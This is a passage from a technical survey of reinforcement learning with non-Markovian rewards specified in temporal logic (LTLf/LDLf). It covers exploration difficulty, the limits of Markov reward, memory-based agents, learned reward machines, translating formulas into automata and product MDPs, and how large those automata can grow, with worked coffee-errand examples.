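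Most of this difficulty comes from ending the episode after a mistake. If wrong events did no harm, the agent would need on average four steps for each correct event and 24 for the whole sequence. Whoever writes the formula therefore has some control over how hard exploration is, for instance by choosing F(c ∧ F o) instead of the stricter (¬o U c) ∧ F o.

The convergence theorem for Q-learning requires the agent to keep trying every action in every state. In the six-event task, an agent can try all four events within a few episodes and still have seen almost none of the 4,096 sequences. Gaon and Brafman conclude that an agent with non-Markovian rewards must explore traces as well as state-action pairs. A first reward can hinder this exploration because Q-learning raises the estimated values of the actions along the rewarded path, so the agent tends to repeat that path and gathers little evidence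 about others.

Small penalties can stop exploration altogether. In *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026) tested agents on a grid with an invisible path to a goal. A step off the path sends the agent back to the start, and the path stays the same for the whole episode. One version added a penalty of 1/128 of the goal reward for each step off the path. The best policy never leaves the path, so the penalty does not affect it. But without further help, all six kinds of network they trained ended with a success rate of zero. The agents stayed on tiles they had already found to be safe until time ran out.

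### Slow credit

We can isolate the effect of updating one step at a time by giving the corridor agent an extra bit that records whether it has the coffee, and having it repeat the best six-step route in every episode, with α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9. The first success changes only the Q-value for the last step. Each further success reaches one step further back, so the Q-value for the first step, which goes left, stays at zero until the sixth success. It then becomes 0.5⁶ × 0.9⁵, or about 0.009, while its correct value is 0.59.

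Discounting further weakens the reward signal on long routes. In a corridor of 101 cells, with the agent in the middle and the coffee and office at opposite ends, the errand takes at least 150 steps. With γ = 0.9, the reward is worth 0.9¹⁴⁹ at the start, or about 0.00000015. An exact table would still rank the actions correctly, but a neural network's ordinary approximation error can easily exceed differences of that size. With γ = 0.99, the same reward is worth 0.22.

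The six-event task shows how slow credit and rare success combine. Suppose the agent knows how many events it has completed, always takes the action with the highest entry, and breaks ties at random. It needs 4,096 episodes on average for its first success. After that, the entry for the sixth event is positive, so the agent gets that event right whenever it reaches it. The value moves back to the fifth event the next time the agent guesses the first five events correctly, which takes another 1,024 episodes on average. Learning all six events takes an average of 4,096 + 1,024 + 256 + 64 + 16 + 4 = 5,460 episodes, three quarters of them before the first reward.

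If every correct event earned a small reward, the same agent would fail three times on average at each event before getting it right. It would therefore need 19 episodes on average, 18 failed and one successful. These rewards require memory too. If the corridor agent sees only its cell and gets a reward every time it enters cell 0, it may learn to stay there and bump into the wall. Rewarding only the first coffee makes the reward non-Markovian again.

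### Tasks that no Markovian reward can express

Changing the reward on the cells does not help the memoryless agent either. Suppose episodes in the corridor never end, so only the reward could depend on the past. With any Markovian reward on cells and actions, the corridor is then an MDP, so one of the 32 deterministic memoryless policies is optimal, but all 32 fail the errand. Therefore, no Markovian reward on cells can make "coffee, then the office" strictly better than every alternative.

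Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) study this limit in general in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*. They consider three types of task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of trajectories of a fixed length. For each type, they prove that there is some task and environment for which no Markovian reward conveys the task to the agent. One example is a grid in which the agent may move in any direction, as long as it always moves in the same one.

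"On the Expressivity of Markov Reward" gives a counterexample with two states and two actions, where the acceptable policies are the two that take different actions in the two states. Suppose a Markovian reward makes both of them optimal. One takes the first action in the first state and the other takes the second action there, so both actions must be optimal in that state. The same holds in the second state. But then the policies that take the same action in both states are optimal too, so the reward fails to exclude them. A Markovian reward cannot make the right action in one state depend on which action the policy takes in the other.

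In a further counterexample, the designer accepts one policy and rejects another that differs from it only in a state the agent never reaches. Both policies have the same return under every reward function.

Abel and colleagues found tasks with no suitable reward in nearly all the settings they tested. For each setting, they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. The share of sets with a suitable reward fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. They also give a polynomial-time algorithm, based on linear programming, that finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists. However, some tasks have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both.

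Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, replied by asking when a goal can be expressed as a Markovian reward. They start from preferences between histories, or between lotteries over histories. If these preferences satisfy four standard axioms of rational choice, every history can be given a utility. The reward for a step can then be the resulting change in utility, but this change may depend on the whole history before the step. A Markovian reward exists exactly when the preferences also satisfy a fifth axiom. Under this axiom, adding the same step to the front of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends only on that step.

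A shared first step can therefore weaken a preference but cannot reverse it or create one. The coffee errand breaks this rule. For an agent without coffee, walking to the office is worth no more than standing still. If the agent first fetches the coffee in both cases, walking to the office becomes better. No factor can produce this change, because zero multiplied by any factor is still zero.

The counterexample with two linked choices also violates the fifth axiom. Bowling and colleagues cite later work by Abel and others that resolves this counterexample by constructing a larger state. A larger state does not resolve the counterexample with the unreachable state, which Bowling and colleagues reject because both policies produce identical histories, so a goal stated over histories cannot favour either policy. The coffee errand resembles the counterexample with linked choices, since adding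 one bit to the state makes its reward Markovian.

Adding memory does not make every goal expressible as a reward. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, show that any single deterministic memoryless policy is optimal under some Markovian reward, but that rankings of policies are much harder to express. Goals they call modal, such as "you should always be able to return to the start", usually have no suitable reward. These goals depend on what the agent could have done, which a trace of its actual behavior does not record.

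### Memory without logic

If the missing ingredient is memory, a logical formula may seem unnecessary, since many learning agents already have some form of memory. The common remedies act on different causes:

| Remedy | How it works | Cause it touches |
|---|---|---|
| History window | treats the last k observations as the state | hidden progress, if k is large enough |
| Recurrent network | carries a learned summary from step to step | hidden progress, if training finds a good summary |
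| Learned automaton | infers a finite memory from rewarded and unrewarded traces | hidden progress, once rewards have occurred |
| Exploration bonus | pays the agent for reaching new situations | rare success |
| Replay | repeats updates on stored episodes | slow credit |
| Reward for each stage | pays for every correct event | rare success and slow credit, given memory |

A history window works well in the small corridor. An agent that sees its last three cells can tell in cell 2 whether it has just come from the coffee, and that is enough for the best plan. In the corridor of 101 cells, the same plan needs a window of 51 cells. About a million billion (2⁵⁰) different windows of that length end in the middle cell, and a table would need separate entries for each, even though one bit would hold the same useful information. The agent also loses track of the coffee it is carrying if it wanders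 for longer than its window covers.

*Q-Learning for Stochastic Control under General Information Structures and Non-Markovian Environments* (2023) recounts a proof that Q-learning with finite windows converges, and that the limit is near-optimal if the process satisfies "filter stability", which roughly means that old information loses its influence over time. The coffee errand does not meet this condition, because a coffee fetched a thousand steps ago still affects the reward. *Beyond Sliding Windows* (2025) proposes that the agent learn which observations to keep in a small memory, so that it can remember events from longer ago than a plain window of the same size can.

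Recurrent networks avoid the fixed length by carrying a vector of numbers from step to step and learning how to update it. In *When Does Reward Teach State?*, Allchin (2026) tested whether reward alone teaches such a network to track its progress. In each task, a hidden automaton reads a string of symbols. The agent chooses about half of them, and the environment draws the rest at random. The agent sees every symbol but never the automaton's state, and it receives a reward of 1 at the end if the final state is accepting. In the parity task, for instance, the string must contain an even number of 1s.

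Because Allchin knew each automaton, he could express scores as a fraction of the best achievable and check whether he could read the automaton's hidden state from the internal features of the network, a GRU (a common recurrent type). When he trained the GRU directly on the correct states, it predicted them perfectly, even on strings four times longer than those in training. A network with a fixed window fell to chance accuracy on the longer strings.

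Training on reward gave much weaker results. Allchin compared two algorithms that adjust the policy directly and do not use a Q-table. With the simpler one, A2C, the agent scored 0.66 on parity, where random play scores 0.67, and its features showed almost no trace of the state. With the stronger one, PPO, it scored about 0.8 and learned part of the state. Five times more training raised A2C's score from 0.51 to 0.95 on a task that requires counting in threes, but made no difference on parity. Extra reward for progress, computed from the known automaton, did help on parity. The network then learned the state about as well as one that Allchin also trained to predict it, so the weak point was credit assignment rather than the network's capacity.

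Allchin also found that the agent usually fails to learn the state of a permutation automaton, a type that can be recognized before training. In such an automaton, no symbol takes two different states to the same next state. The agent failed on 86 of the 103 permutation automata he had held out for testing. Parity is an example, since a 1 always swaps "even" and "odd" and the agent can't determine the current state from any single symbol. The coffee errand's automaton is not a permutation automaton, because picking up coffee leads to "has coffee" whatever came before.

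Allchin's agents had the most trouble with permutation automata. A permutation automaton that needs more than one state has to count in cycles, which LDLf can express but LTLf cannot. This is encouraging for tasks stated in LTLf, but it doesn't guarantee that agents will learn them, because Allchin's agents also failed on some other kinds of automata.

Malegaonkar and colleagues ran experiments that separate the effects of memory and exploration. On the invisible-path grid, they trained five networks with memory and one without, each with several rewards, and ran every combination ten times. The table below shows the success rates. E3B is an exploration bonus that rewards the agent for observations unlike those it has already had in the same episode.

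| Network | Goal reward only | Goal reward and exploration bonus | Goal reward and payment for progress | Goal reward and payment for revisiting known tiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| GRU | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| LSTM | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.06 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.44 | 0.02 |
| RetNet | 0.16 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.07 |
| GatedDeltaNet | 0.17 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.02 |

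Memory helped little without a bonus, because the agents seldom found enough of the path to have anything useful to remember. For agents with no memory, the bonus either made no difference or lowered performance. RetNet and GatedDeltaNet, two newer designs, gained most from having both. The last two columns show that frequent reward is not enough by itself. Rewarding progress along the path helped every network with memory, but rewarding returns to known tiles just as often severely hurt the performance of all of them.

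The pattern differed in a second task, where the agent had to find an object near the start and remember it until a distant junction. With the bonus, GRU and LSTM rose from 0.50, which is chance level, to 0.92 and 0.98. Any recurrent network can easily remember one fact once the agent has a reason to look for it. "Coffee, then the office" also requires remembering only one fact, so a recurrent network with good exploration is a serious alternative to a formula there. The case for explicit structure is stronger when the sequence is long or the first reward is very rare.

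### Learning the automaton from experience

An agent can also try to learn the missing memory explicitly, as Gaon and Brafman proposed for rewards that the agent's designer has not specified. Their agent stores its traces and their rewards, and a separate algorithm infers a finite automaton that accepts exactly the rewarded traces. The automaton's current state then becomes part of the agent's state. Whenever the automaton changes, the agent replays its stored traces to fill in the new Q-table, which also speeds up credit assignment.

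Gaon and Brafman tried two ways of inferring the automaton. The L\* algorithm uses two kinds of query. To answer a query about a particular trace, the agent tries to produce that trace and sees whether a reward follows. To check whether a proposed automaton is correct, the agent looks for a trace that contradicts it. The other method, EDSM, works without queries, by arranging the stored traces in a tree and merging states that seem to behave alike. Gaon and Brafman combined each method with Q-learning and with R-max, an algorithm that learns a model of the environment and treats whatever it has not yet tried as highly rewarding.

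The combinations with L\* provably converge to an optimal policy with probability 1 if a finite automaton can describe the reward, the agent keeps trying every action with some minimum probability, and the underlying learning algorithm converges on ordinary MDPs. Like the theorem for plain Q-learning, this result doesn't limit how long convergence takes.

The first test was a row of slot machine arms in which the reward depended on the sequence of pulls, for example arm 1 four times in a row and then arm 3. There is only one state, so a plain learner settles on a single arm and earns 0. An agent that had the correct automaton at the start found the best policy in under 100,000 steps. Among the agents that had to infer the automaton, those using L\* did much better than those using EDSM, because any sequence of pulls is easy to reproduce, so L\* got quick answers to its queries.

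The second test was a five-by-five grid where a robot cleans stains and picks up fruit, and where a move goes in the intended direction only 60% of the time. In one version, the robot earned a reward for picking fruit after cleaning all the stains. R-max with the correct automaton found the best policy after about 2 million steps. With EDSM it came close after about 8 million, and with L\* it made no real progress because the robot could rarely reproduce the traces that L\* queried. In another version, the reward required two moves to the right just before the pick. L\* led to the best policy after about 10 million steps, EDSM got stuck on a worse one, and the plain algorithms never earned the reward.

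These numbers measure how much worse the agent does when it isn't given the automaton. They also show that inference depends on exploration, since neither method can learn what earns a reward until the agent has earned one. Gaon and Brafman call better exploration of traces the most interesting open question.

Their method assumes deterministic rewards, so noise is a further obstacle. An agent that chooses its moves by coin flip and sees only its cell earns 1 about a third of the time when it steps right in cell 3. A random Markovian reward could give the same average, so the average can't show whether the reward is random or depends on order. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) extends the approach to random rewards. It uses a version of the reward machine, a finite-state machine that reads labels and outputs rewards, in which the outputs can be random.

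In recent comparisons, learned automata have mostly outperformed recurrent networks. Dewidar and Umili (2025), in *Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines*, trained a system that learns the automaton and the labelling function together, from coordinates or images. On navigation tasks stated in LTLf, it generally obtained more reward than recurrent networks. Its lead was largest on tasks with places to avoid, where a mistake brings an immediate penalty and the reward is less sparse. However, they told the system how many symbols to expect, which a user would often not know. They also trained both the system and the recurrent networks with A2C. Allchin's networks learned little with that algorithm, so a better-trained recurrent network might narrow the gap.

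*Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) used the stronger PPO for its recurrent baseline. Its method infers a reward machine from labels that are sometimes wrong, and keeps a probability for each state the machine might be in. The method outperformed the recurrent agent and did about as well as agents with handwritten machines. It also gives the agent extra reward for probable progress, so its advantage may not come from memory alone.

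Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026), in *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, infer the reward machine even without seeing rewards or labels. They use information about a policy instead, so their method helps only if someone already has a policy for the task.

An agent that can observe the automaton's state can use its experience much more efficiently. A plain learner treats each pair of cell and automaton state as a new situation, so after picking up the coffee it has to learn again that a step right from cell 2 leads to cell 3. Trapasso, Iocchi and Patrizi (2025), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in Discrete-Action Non-Markovian Reward Decision Processes*, describe an algorithm, QR-Max, that learns such movements once and reuses them in every automaton state. It needed between a tenth and a hundredth of the experience that standard R-max and other methods required.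 QR-Max has to be given the automaton's state at every step, and the researchers leave inferring that state to future work. When the task is written as an LTLf formula, the agent has nothing to infer, because the formula determines an automaton.

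## Turning a formula into an automaton and a solvable decision problem

For every LTLf or LDLf formula, there is a deterministic finite automaton (DFA) that accepts exactly the traces on which the formula is true. A DFA has finitely many states, of which one is initial and some are accepting. Its transition function δ(q, ℓ) gives the next state from state q on label ℓ. To evaluate a trace, we start in the initial state and apply δ to each label in order. The formula is true if the last state reached is accepting. If the agent can observe the DFA's current state, the DFA becomes its task automaton and provides the memory that the corridor agent lacked.

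### Coffee on request and closing a door

Brafman and colleagues use G(r → F c) as one of their main examples. The formula requires every request to be met with coffee, either immediately or later. Its automaton has two states, "nothing owed" and "coffee owed", and starts in "nothing owed", which is accepting. A label with a request and no coffee moves it to "coffee owed", and the next label with coffee moves it back. Further requests before the coffee arrives don't change the state, so one coffee can answer several requests.

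Another example, from *Specifying Non-Markovian Rewards in MDPs Using LDL on Finite Traces (Preliminary Version)* (Brafman, De Giacomo and Patrizi, 2017), is a robot that should close every door immediately after opening it. The paper's LDLf formula requires this, but the LTLf formula it presents as equivalent, G(open → F close), allows any delay. The trace {open}, ∅, {close} satisfies the LTLf formula but violates the LDLf one. A correct LTLf version is G(open → X close).

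G(open → F close) has the same two-state automaton as the coffee-on-request formula, with different labels. G(open → X close) needs a third state, "too late", which the automaton enters if the label after an opening does not contain "close" and then never leaves. A robot that is one step late can therefore never earn reward again under the second formula, though it still can under the first.

### From formula to automaton

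De Giacomo and Vardi, in *Synthesis for LTL and LDL on Finite Traces*, give an algorithm for the first half of the translation. It relies on splitting each temporal operator into a part about the current label and a part about the rest of the trace:

- F φ is equivalent to φ ∨ X F φ
- φ₁ U φ₂ is equivalent to φ₂ ∨ (φ₁ ∧ X(φ₁ U φ₂))
- G φ is equivalent to φ ∧ N G φ

Once we know the current label, every fact outside a "next" becomes true or false, which leaves a condition on the labels still to come.

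By the first rule, the coffee errand F(c ∧ X F o) is equivalent to (c ∧ X F o) ∨ X F(c ∧ X F o). If the current label has no coffee, the left half is false, so the rest of the trace must satisfy the original formula. If the label has coffee, the rest of the trace must satisfy either F o or the original formula. The algorithm turns these two options into possible next states.

The result is a nondeterministic finite automaton (NFA), in which a state can have several next states for the same label. It accepts a trace if at least one sequence of choices ends in an accepting state. The NFA for the errand has three states: "errand" (the whole formula remains), "delivery" (only F o remains) and "done" (nothing remains). In general, each state is a set of subformulas that must all hold, so the number of states is at most exponential in the length of the formula.

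An NFA is no use as a memory here, because the right choice can depend on labels that the agent has not seen yet. The standard remedy, the subset construction, keeps track of every state the NFA could be in. For the errand, with the three labels that occur in the corridor, it gives this table:

| Possible NFA states | After ∅ | After {coffee} | After {office} |
|---|---|---|---|
| {errand} | {errand} | {errand, delivery} | {errand} |
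| {errand, delivery} | {errand, delivery} | {errand, delivery} | {errand, done} |
| {errand, done} | {errand, done} | {errand, delivery, done} | {errand, done} |
| {errand, delivery, done} | {errand, delivery, done} | {errand, delivery, done} | {errand, done} |

Each row is a single state of a DFA, and a row is accepting if it contains "done". Three NFA states have eight subsets, but only these four are reachable. The last two rows accept whatever follows, so minimisation merges them. That leaves three states, which we can call "no coffee", "has coffee" and "finished".

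### The corridor again, with memory

The product MDP has a state for each pair of a cell and an automaton state. An action moves the agent exactly as before, and the label of the cell it enters then moves the automaton. In symbols, the probability of going from (s, q) to (s′, q′) under action a is

p′(s′, q′ | s, q, a) = p(s′ | s, a) if q′ = δ(q, L(s, a, s′)), and 0 otherwise

The corridor has five cells and the automaton three states, so there are 15 pairs. Five of them are finished and ten are unfinished. The agent receives 1 when the automaton enters "finished", and the episode ends. With γ = 0.9, the best actions and optimal values are:

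| Cell | No coffee | Has coffee |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | never occurs | right, 0.73 |
| 1 | left, 0.66 | right, 0.81 |
| 2 | left, 0.59 | right, 0.90 |
| 3 | left, 0.53 | right, 1 |
| 4 | left, 0.48 | never occurs |

Each value is 0.9 raised to one less than the number of steps still needed. Two of the ten unfinished pairs never occur, because entering cell 0 always provides coffee and entering cell 4 with coffee finishes the errand.

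The conflict in cell 2 is gone because the cell now has two rows in the Q-table. Without coffee, going left is worth 0.59 and going right 0.48. With coffee, going left is worth 0.73 and going right 0.90. The reward is Markovian over pairs of cell and automaton state, so Watkins and Dayan's convergence theorem applies.

The automaton records what the agent has done but does not help it find the coffee, and the reward is as sparse as before. The agent can encounter eight unfinished pairs with two actions each, and of these 16 combinations, only stepping right from cell 3 with coffee earns a reward. An agent that flips a coin to choose each action still needs 34 steps on average to earn its first reward.

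The exact values depend on which state's label the automaton reads at each step. In the product that Brafman and colleagues define, it reads the label of the state the agent is leaving. The agent would then earn the reward one step later, on the move after it reaches the office, so the start would be worth 0.9⁶, or about 0.53.

The agent can learn without anyone writing the product down first if the automaton runs alongside the environment and the automaton's state is added to what the agent observes. *Temporal Logic Monitoring Rewards via Transducers* (De Giacomo, Favorito and colleagues) explains that ordinary Q-learning then works even if the agent knows neither the transition probabilities nor the formulas.

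### Why the optimal policy carries over

The product is useful only if solving it also solves the original problem. Brafman and colleagues prove this with a definition of equivalence from Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove. Let τ be the function that drops the automaton state from a pair, and let σ be the function that adds the initial automaton state to an environment state. The original process and the product are equivalent if three conditions hold:

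1. Applying σ and then τ returns the state we started with.
2. Whenever action a can lead from s₁ to s₂ in the original, each pair that contains s₁ has exactly one successor under a that contains s₂, and the probability is the same.
3. Matching histories, which start in s₀ and σ(s₀) and pass through the same environment states and actions, earn the same reward.

The equivalence theorem states that a process whose rewards come from LTLf or LDLf formulas is equivalent to its product with their automata.

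The first condition is immediate. The second holds because the automaton is deterministic. s₁, a and s₂ determine the label, and the label determines the next automaton state, so each history of the original matches exactly one history of the product, with the same probability. The third condition holds because the automaton state in the product is always the one the automaton reaches on the trace so far. This state is accepting exactly when the formula is true of that trace, so both processes give the reward at the same moments.

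An optimal policy for the product therefore yields an optimal policy for the original. The agent runs the automaton on its history and takes the action that the product policy assigns to the current pair. If another policy earned more in the original, it would also earn more in the product, so the product policy would not be optimal.

The proof fails for an NFA. When the agent enters cell 0, the NFA allows both "errand" and "delivery", so the pair has two successors and the second condition does not hold. The theorem also assumes that the environment's transitions are Markovian. If a door jammed after its tenth use, the product would not be an MDP, because the automaton for a coffee formula would not record how many times the door had been used.

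When there are several formulas, each gets its own automaton. For example, *Optimal Constrained sc-LTL Planning in MDPs via Switching Policies* (2026) combines one MDP with two automata, one for each formula that the planner has to consider. Each path of the original MDP still matches exactly one path of the resulting product.

### When the reward is paid

The timing of rewards hardly matters in the corridor, where the episode ends with the first reward, but it matters a great deal for coffee on request. Suppose someone asks for coffee only in the first step of a ten-step episode, and γ = 1. If the robot receives a reward of 1 after every step at which G(r → F c) is true, it gets a total of 7 by delivering at step 4 and 1 by delivering at step 10. If it is rewarded only for the completed trace, it gets 1 either way and has no reason to deliver sooner.

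With several formulas, the two schemes can favour different goals. Suppose one formula, F(k ∧ last), gives a reward of 1 if the robot is now in the kitchen, and another, F(o ∧ last), gives 1 if it is now in the office. If rewards are given at every step, the robot can collect both by visiting one room after the other, but if they are given only for the completed trace, it can collect just one, because it cannot end in two rooms. Brafman and colleagues explain that an agent rewarded only at the end must make as many formulas as possible true at once, since it gets no reward for those it satisfied earlier.

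To reward completed traces within the same construction, they add an action "stop", which only makes a new fact "done" true and after which no action is possible. They then replace each reward formula φ by done ∧ φ. Strictly, "done" alone refers to the first label of the trace, so the formula should be (F done) ∧ φ. The agent now also has to decide when to stop, and it should stop when φ is true.

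Under step-by-step payment, the formula itself can control the timing. For a goal g, the appendix to the 2017 version by Brafman and colleagues includes the first two of these:

| Formula | When it pays |
|---|---|
| F g | at every step from the first g onward |
| ¬g U (g ∧ last) | only at the first g |
| F(g ∧ last) | at every g |

Brafman and colleagues observe that if only completed traces are rewarded, the reward comes as a "surprise" when the agent chooses "stop", with nothing beforehand to guide it. In 2017 they suggested addressing this with ideas from runtime monitoring, in which software checks a formula while a system is still running.

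### Four truth values

De Giacomo, Favorito and colleagues carried out this suggestion in 2020. A monitor distinguishes between a formula that is true so far and one that will stay true whatever happens. After each step, exactly one of four conditions holds:

- temporarily true: the trace satisfies the formula, but some continuation does not
- temporarily false: the trace does not satisfy the formula, but some continuation does
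- permanently true: the trace and all its continuations satisfy the formula
- permanently false: neither the trace nor any continuation satisfies the formula

The DFA already contains this information. An accepting state is permanently true if every state reachable from it is accepting, and temporarily true otherwise. The same test with the roles reversed classifies the other states. The four formulas discussed so far behave differently:

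| Formula | Values over time |
|---|---|
| F(c ∧ X F o) | temporarily false until the errand is done, then permanently true |
| (¬o U c) ∧ F o | the same, except that an office visit before any coffee makes it permanently false |
| G(r → F c) | temporarily true when nothing is owed, temporarily false when coffee is owed, never permanent |
| G(open → X close) | temporarily true, temporarily false just after an opening, permanently false once the robot is late |

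A *monitoring reward* assigns four numbers to one formula, in order, for when it is temporarily true, temporarily false, permanently true, and permanently false. The state of the formula's automaton determines which condition holds, so the product needs no additional states.

For a taxi that must pick up a passenger (p) and then drop the passenger off at the right place (q), De Giacomo and colleagues use F(p ∧ F q) with the rewards 0, −1, +20 and 0. The taxi loses 1 for every step until it finishes and then receives 20. For a walk along a cliff, they use ¬cliff U goal with the rewards 0, −1, +1 and −100. Falling off the cliff makes the formula permanently false, so the agent receives the −100 penalty at once. It would receive the penalty again at every later step, so the episode should end at the fall.

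The scheme is easy to misuse. The taxi should also lose 10 points for each illegal pick-up or drop-off, and the paper uses F bad_action with the numbers −10, 0, 0 and 0 for this. But F bad_action is temporarily false until the first illegal action and permanently true afterwards. It is never temporarily true, so the taxi never loses the points. Moving −10 to the third position would penalize the taxi at every step after the first illegal action. F(bad_action ∧ last) with the original four numbers works, because it is temporarily true exactly when the latest action was illegal.

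Monitoring rewards give more frequent feedback but do not necessarily measure progress. In the corridor, F(c ∧ X F o) is temporarily false both before and after the agent picks up the coffee. With the taxi's numbers, the agent would receive a reward of −1 in either case, including on the step when it picks up the coffee. This penalty can still help exploration. If the Q-table starts at zero, the entries for actions the agent has tried soon fall below zero, so it turns to actions it has tried less.

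"Permanently" also refers to all possible label sequences, including those the environment can't produce. If the coffee machine is broken, the monitor will always report F(c ∧ X F o) as temporarily false, even though the errand has become impossible.

### How large the automaton can become

De Giacomo and Vardi note that translating the formula into an NFA can take exponential time, and converting the NFA into a DFA can add a second exponential. In the worst case, the number of DFA states is doubly exponential in the length of the formula.

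The second step alone can produce large automata. For example, the condition "the tenth label from the end contains p" can be written as F(p ∧ X X X X X X X X X last). An NFA for it needs only 11 states, because it can stay in its start state until it nondeterministically leaves on some p, then count nine more labels. A DFA has only one possible transition for each label, so its states must track which of the last ten labels contained p, which requires 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states.

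Any DFA for this formula needs at least 1,024 states, because it must distinguish every pattern of p over the last ten labels. For example, if two traces differ on p in the third of their last ten labels, adding the same two labels to both makes that third label the tenth from the end. The formula is then true of one trace and false of the other, so the DFA must have been in different states before the labels were added. In the corridor, a reward for this condition would turn five cells into 5,120 pairs of cell and DFA state.

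Since the formula contains nine X operators, this growth is only singly exponential. De Giacomo and colleagues describe a task with doubly exponential growth. An agent performs blocks of n actions, with a marker after each block. When it observes a command, it must repeat a block it has already performed. With two possible actions, there are 2ⁿ different blocks, and the automaton must track which of them have occurred. That gives 2^(2ⁿ) possible sets, which is 256 for n = 3 and more than four billion for n = 5. The formula's length grows only as n². Every reward machine for this task must be about this large, so a better translation could not make it much smaller.

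Ordinary tasks usually need much smaller automata. Brafman and colleagues cite experiments from 2005 in which most automata stayed manageable. The six test tasks in *Using Experience Classification for Training Non-Markovian Tasks* (Miao, Lu and colleagues, 2023) have automata with 4 to 17 states. In one task, the agent must touch a red, a blue and a green ball in strict order, which takes four states for the stages and one for failure. The largest automaton is for a task that combines two such sequences, which the agent may interleave. It has 4 × 4 stages and one failure state, 17 in all. Ten such sequences would need more than a million states, so a long list of independent requirements is more likely to make an automaton unmanageable than nested operators are.

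When several formulas have separate rewards, the size of the combined automaton also depends on whether we need to know which formula produced each reward. Brafman and colleagues prove that if we do, combining minimal automata gives a minimal automaton, so we can add a formula without redoing the rest. De Giacomo and colleagues drop that requirement and merge everything into one machine that outputs only the total reward.

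The merged machine can be much smaller than the combination of separate automata. Suppose there are n rewards, and the i-th is given once, at step i, if a particular fact is the only one true at that step. The combination has at least on the order of n! states, although an agent would never reach most of them. The merged machine only has to count steps, so its size grows in proportion to n.

### Formulas about the past

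One way to avoid the second exponential is to write the formula about the past. De Giacomo, Di Stasio and colleagues survey a version of LTLf that is evaluated at the last position of the trace and looks backwards in *Pure-Past Linear Temporal and Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*. Y φ means that φ was true one step ago. φ₁ S φ₂ ("φ₁ since φ₂") means that φ₂ was true at some point up to now and φ₁ has been true at every step since. "Once φ" is short for true S φ. The formula for rewarding arrival at the office after an earlier coffee is o ∧ Y once c, which is shorter than F(c ∧ X F(o ∧ last)).

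A DFA can evaluate such a formula by storing one bit for each subformula, its truth value at the current step. Only the new label and the old bits are needed to update them:

- Y φ is true now if φ was true at the previous step
- φ₁ S φ₂ is true now if φ₂ is true now, or if φ₁ is true now and φ₁ S φ₂ was true at the previous step

With n subformulas there are at most 2ⁿ combinations of bits, so the growth is singly exponential. The same method fails for F o because its current truth value can depend on labels that have not arrived yet. De Giacomo and colleagues prove the bound differently. They replace each past operator with its future counterpart, so that the formula describes the reversed traces, and then apply a 1981 result on automata for reversed languages. The time needed to solve an MDP falls from doubly to singly exponential in the length of the reward formula.

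The past and future versions can express exactly the same conditions, but translating from one to the other may take more work than it saves. The best known method can make the formula triply exponentially longer, and nobody knows whether this is avoidable. Whoever specifies the reward therefore has to write the formula in the past version from the start. This is often natural, since the reward after each step depends on what has already happened. Some rules are also simpler in the past version. For example, "every entry followed a new permission" is ¬once(s ∧ ¬Y(¬s S p)), while the future version in the earlier section had to restart its condition after each entry.

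Past operators do not shrink every automaton. "The tenth label from the end contains p" is written as p with nine Ys in front, and its smallest DFA still has 1,024 states. The task of repeating a block still needs 2^(2ⁿ) states, so any pure-past formula for it must be exponentially long.

### Building only what the agent reaches

Another option is to build the automaton only as it is needed. Brafman and colleagues keep only the current set of possible NFA states and compute the next set when a label arrives. This performs the subset construction one step at a time, without building the NFA first. An episode of 100 steps creates at most 101 DFA states, however many the full automaton would have.

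The drawback is that some of these states may be duplicates. In the errand's table, {errand, done} and {errand, delivery, done} accept the same continuations, but without minimisation a Q-learner would learn about each separately. Brafman and colleagues find it attractive to build and minimise the automata in advance, because reward formulas are typically much smaller than the environment.

The same choice arises in synthesis, the problem of finding a strategy that satisfies a formula whatever the environment does. In *A Compositional Framework for On-the-Fly LTLf Synthesis*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2025) call DFA construction the main difficulty in synthesis. Some tools build the DFA from minimised parts and others build it while searching for a strategy, and neither approach is always better. Li and colleagues combine the two for large conjunctions of small formulas, and their tool solves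 a notable number of problems that other tools cannot. *On-the-fly LTLf Synthesis under Partial Observability* (2026) extends construction on demand to agents that cannot observe every fact and so have to track the set of states the automaton might be in. All these methods save work when the search visits only a small part of the automaton, but they don't improve the worst case.

### A linear encoding

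Miao and colleagues describe their translation from LTLf to an MDP as linear. It is linear in the number of automaton states, not in the length of the formula, so it does not avoid the exponential growth. Some earlier encodings, including one of their own, used a separate true-or-false variable for each automaton state, which gives 2^|Q| × |S| combinations for |Q| automaton states and |S| environment states. Since the automaton is in only one state at a time, a single variable with |Q| possible values is enough, and the total is |Q| × |S|. For the corridor, that is 15 instead of 40.

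The practical gain is smaller than these formulas suggest, because an agent never encounters most of the extra combinations. For the task with 17 automaton states, the new encoding reduces the number of combinations by a factor of more than 7,000, but training time with one of the two algorithms fell only from 13,258 to 11,886 seconds, about 10%. The average reduction over all tasks was 12%.

They also use the automaton to decide which experience the agent should replay. They rank automaton states by the average length of the paths from them to acceptance, and sort stored steps by the rank of the state each one led to. The agent more often replays steps that led close to the goal. It also replays failures often, since these get the second-highest rank. It also receives extra reward for moving to automaton states nearer the goal.

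Miao and colleagues tested this on tasks where an agent had to touch moving balls in order or a cart had to pass through regions in order. On the 17-state task, one standard algorithm earned about six times as much reward per step with the full method as without it. Adding only the extra reward from an earlier method increased reward per step by 41%. On the two simpler ball tasks, however, the same algorithm did better with a common form of prioritised replay that ignores the automaton than with the full method.

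## The office grid world: learning with a reward machine

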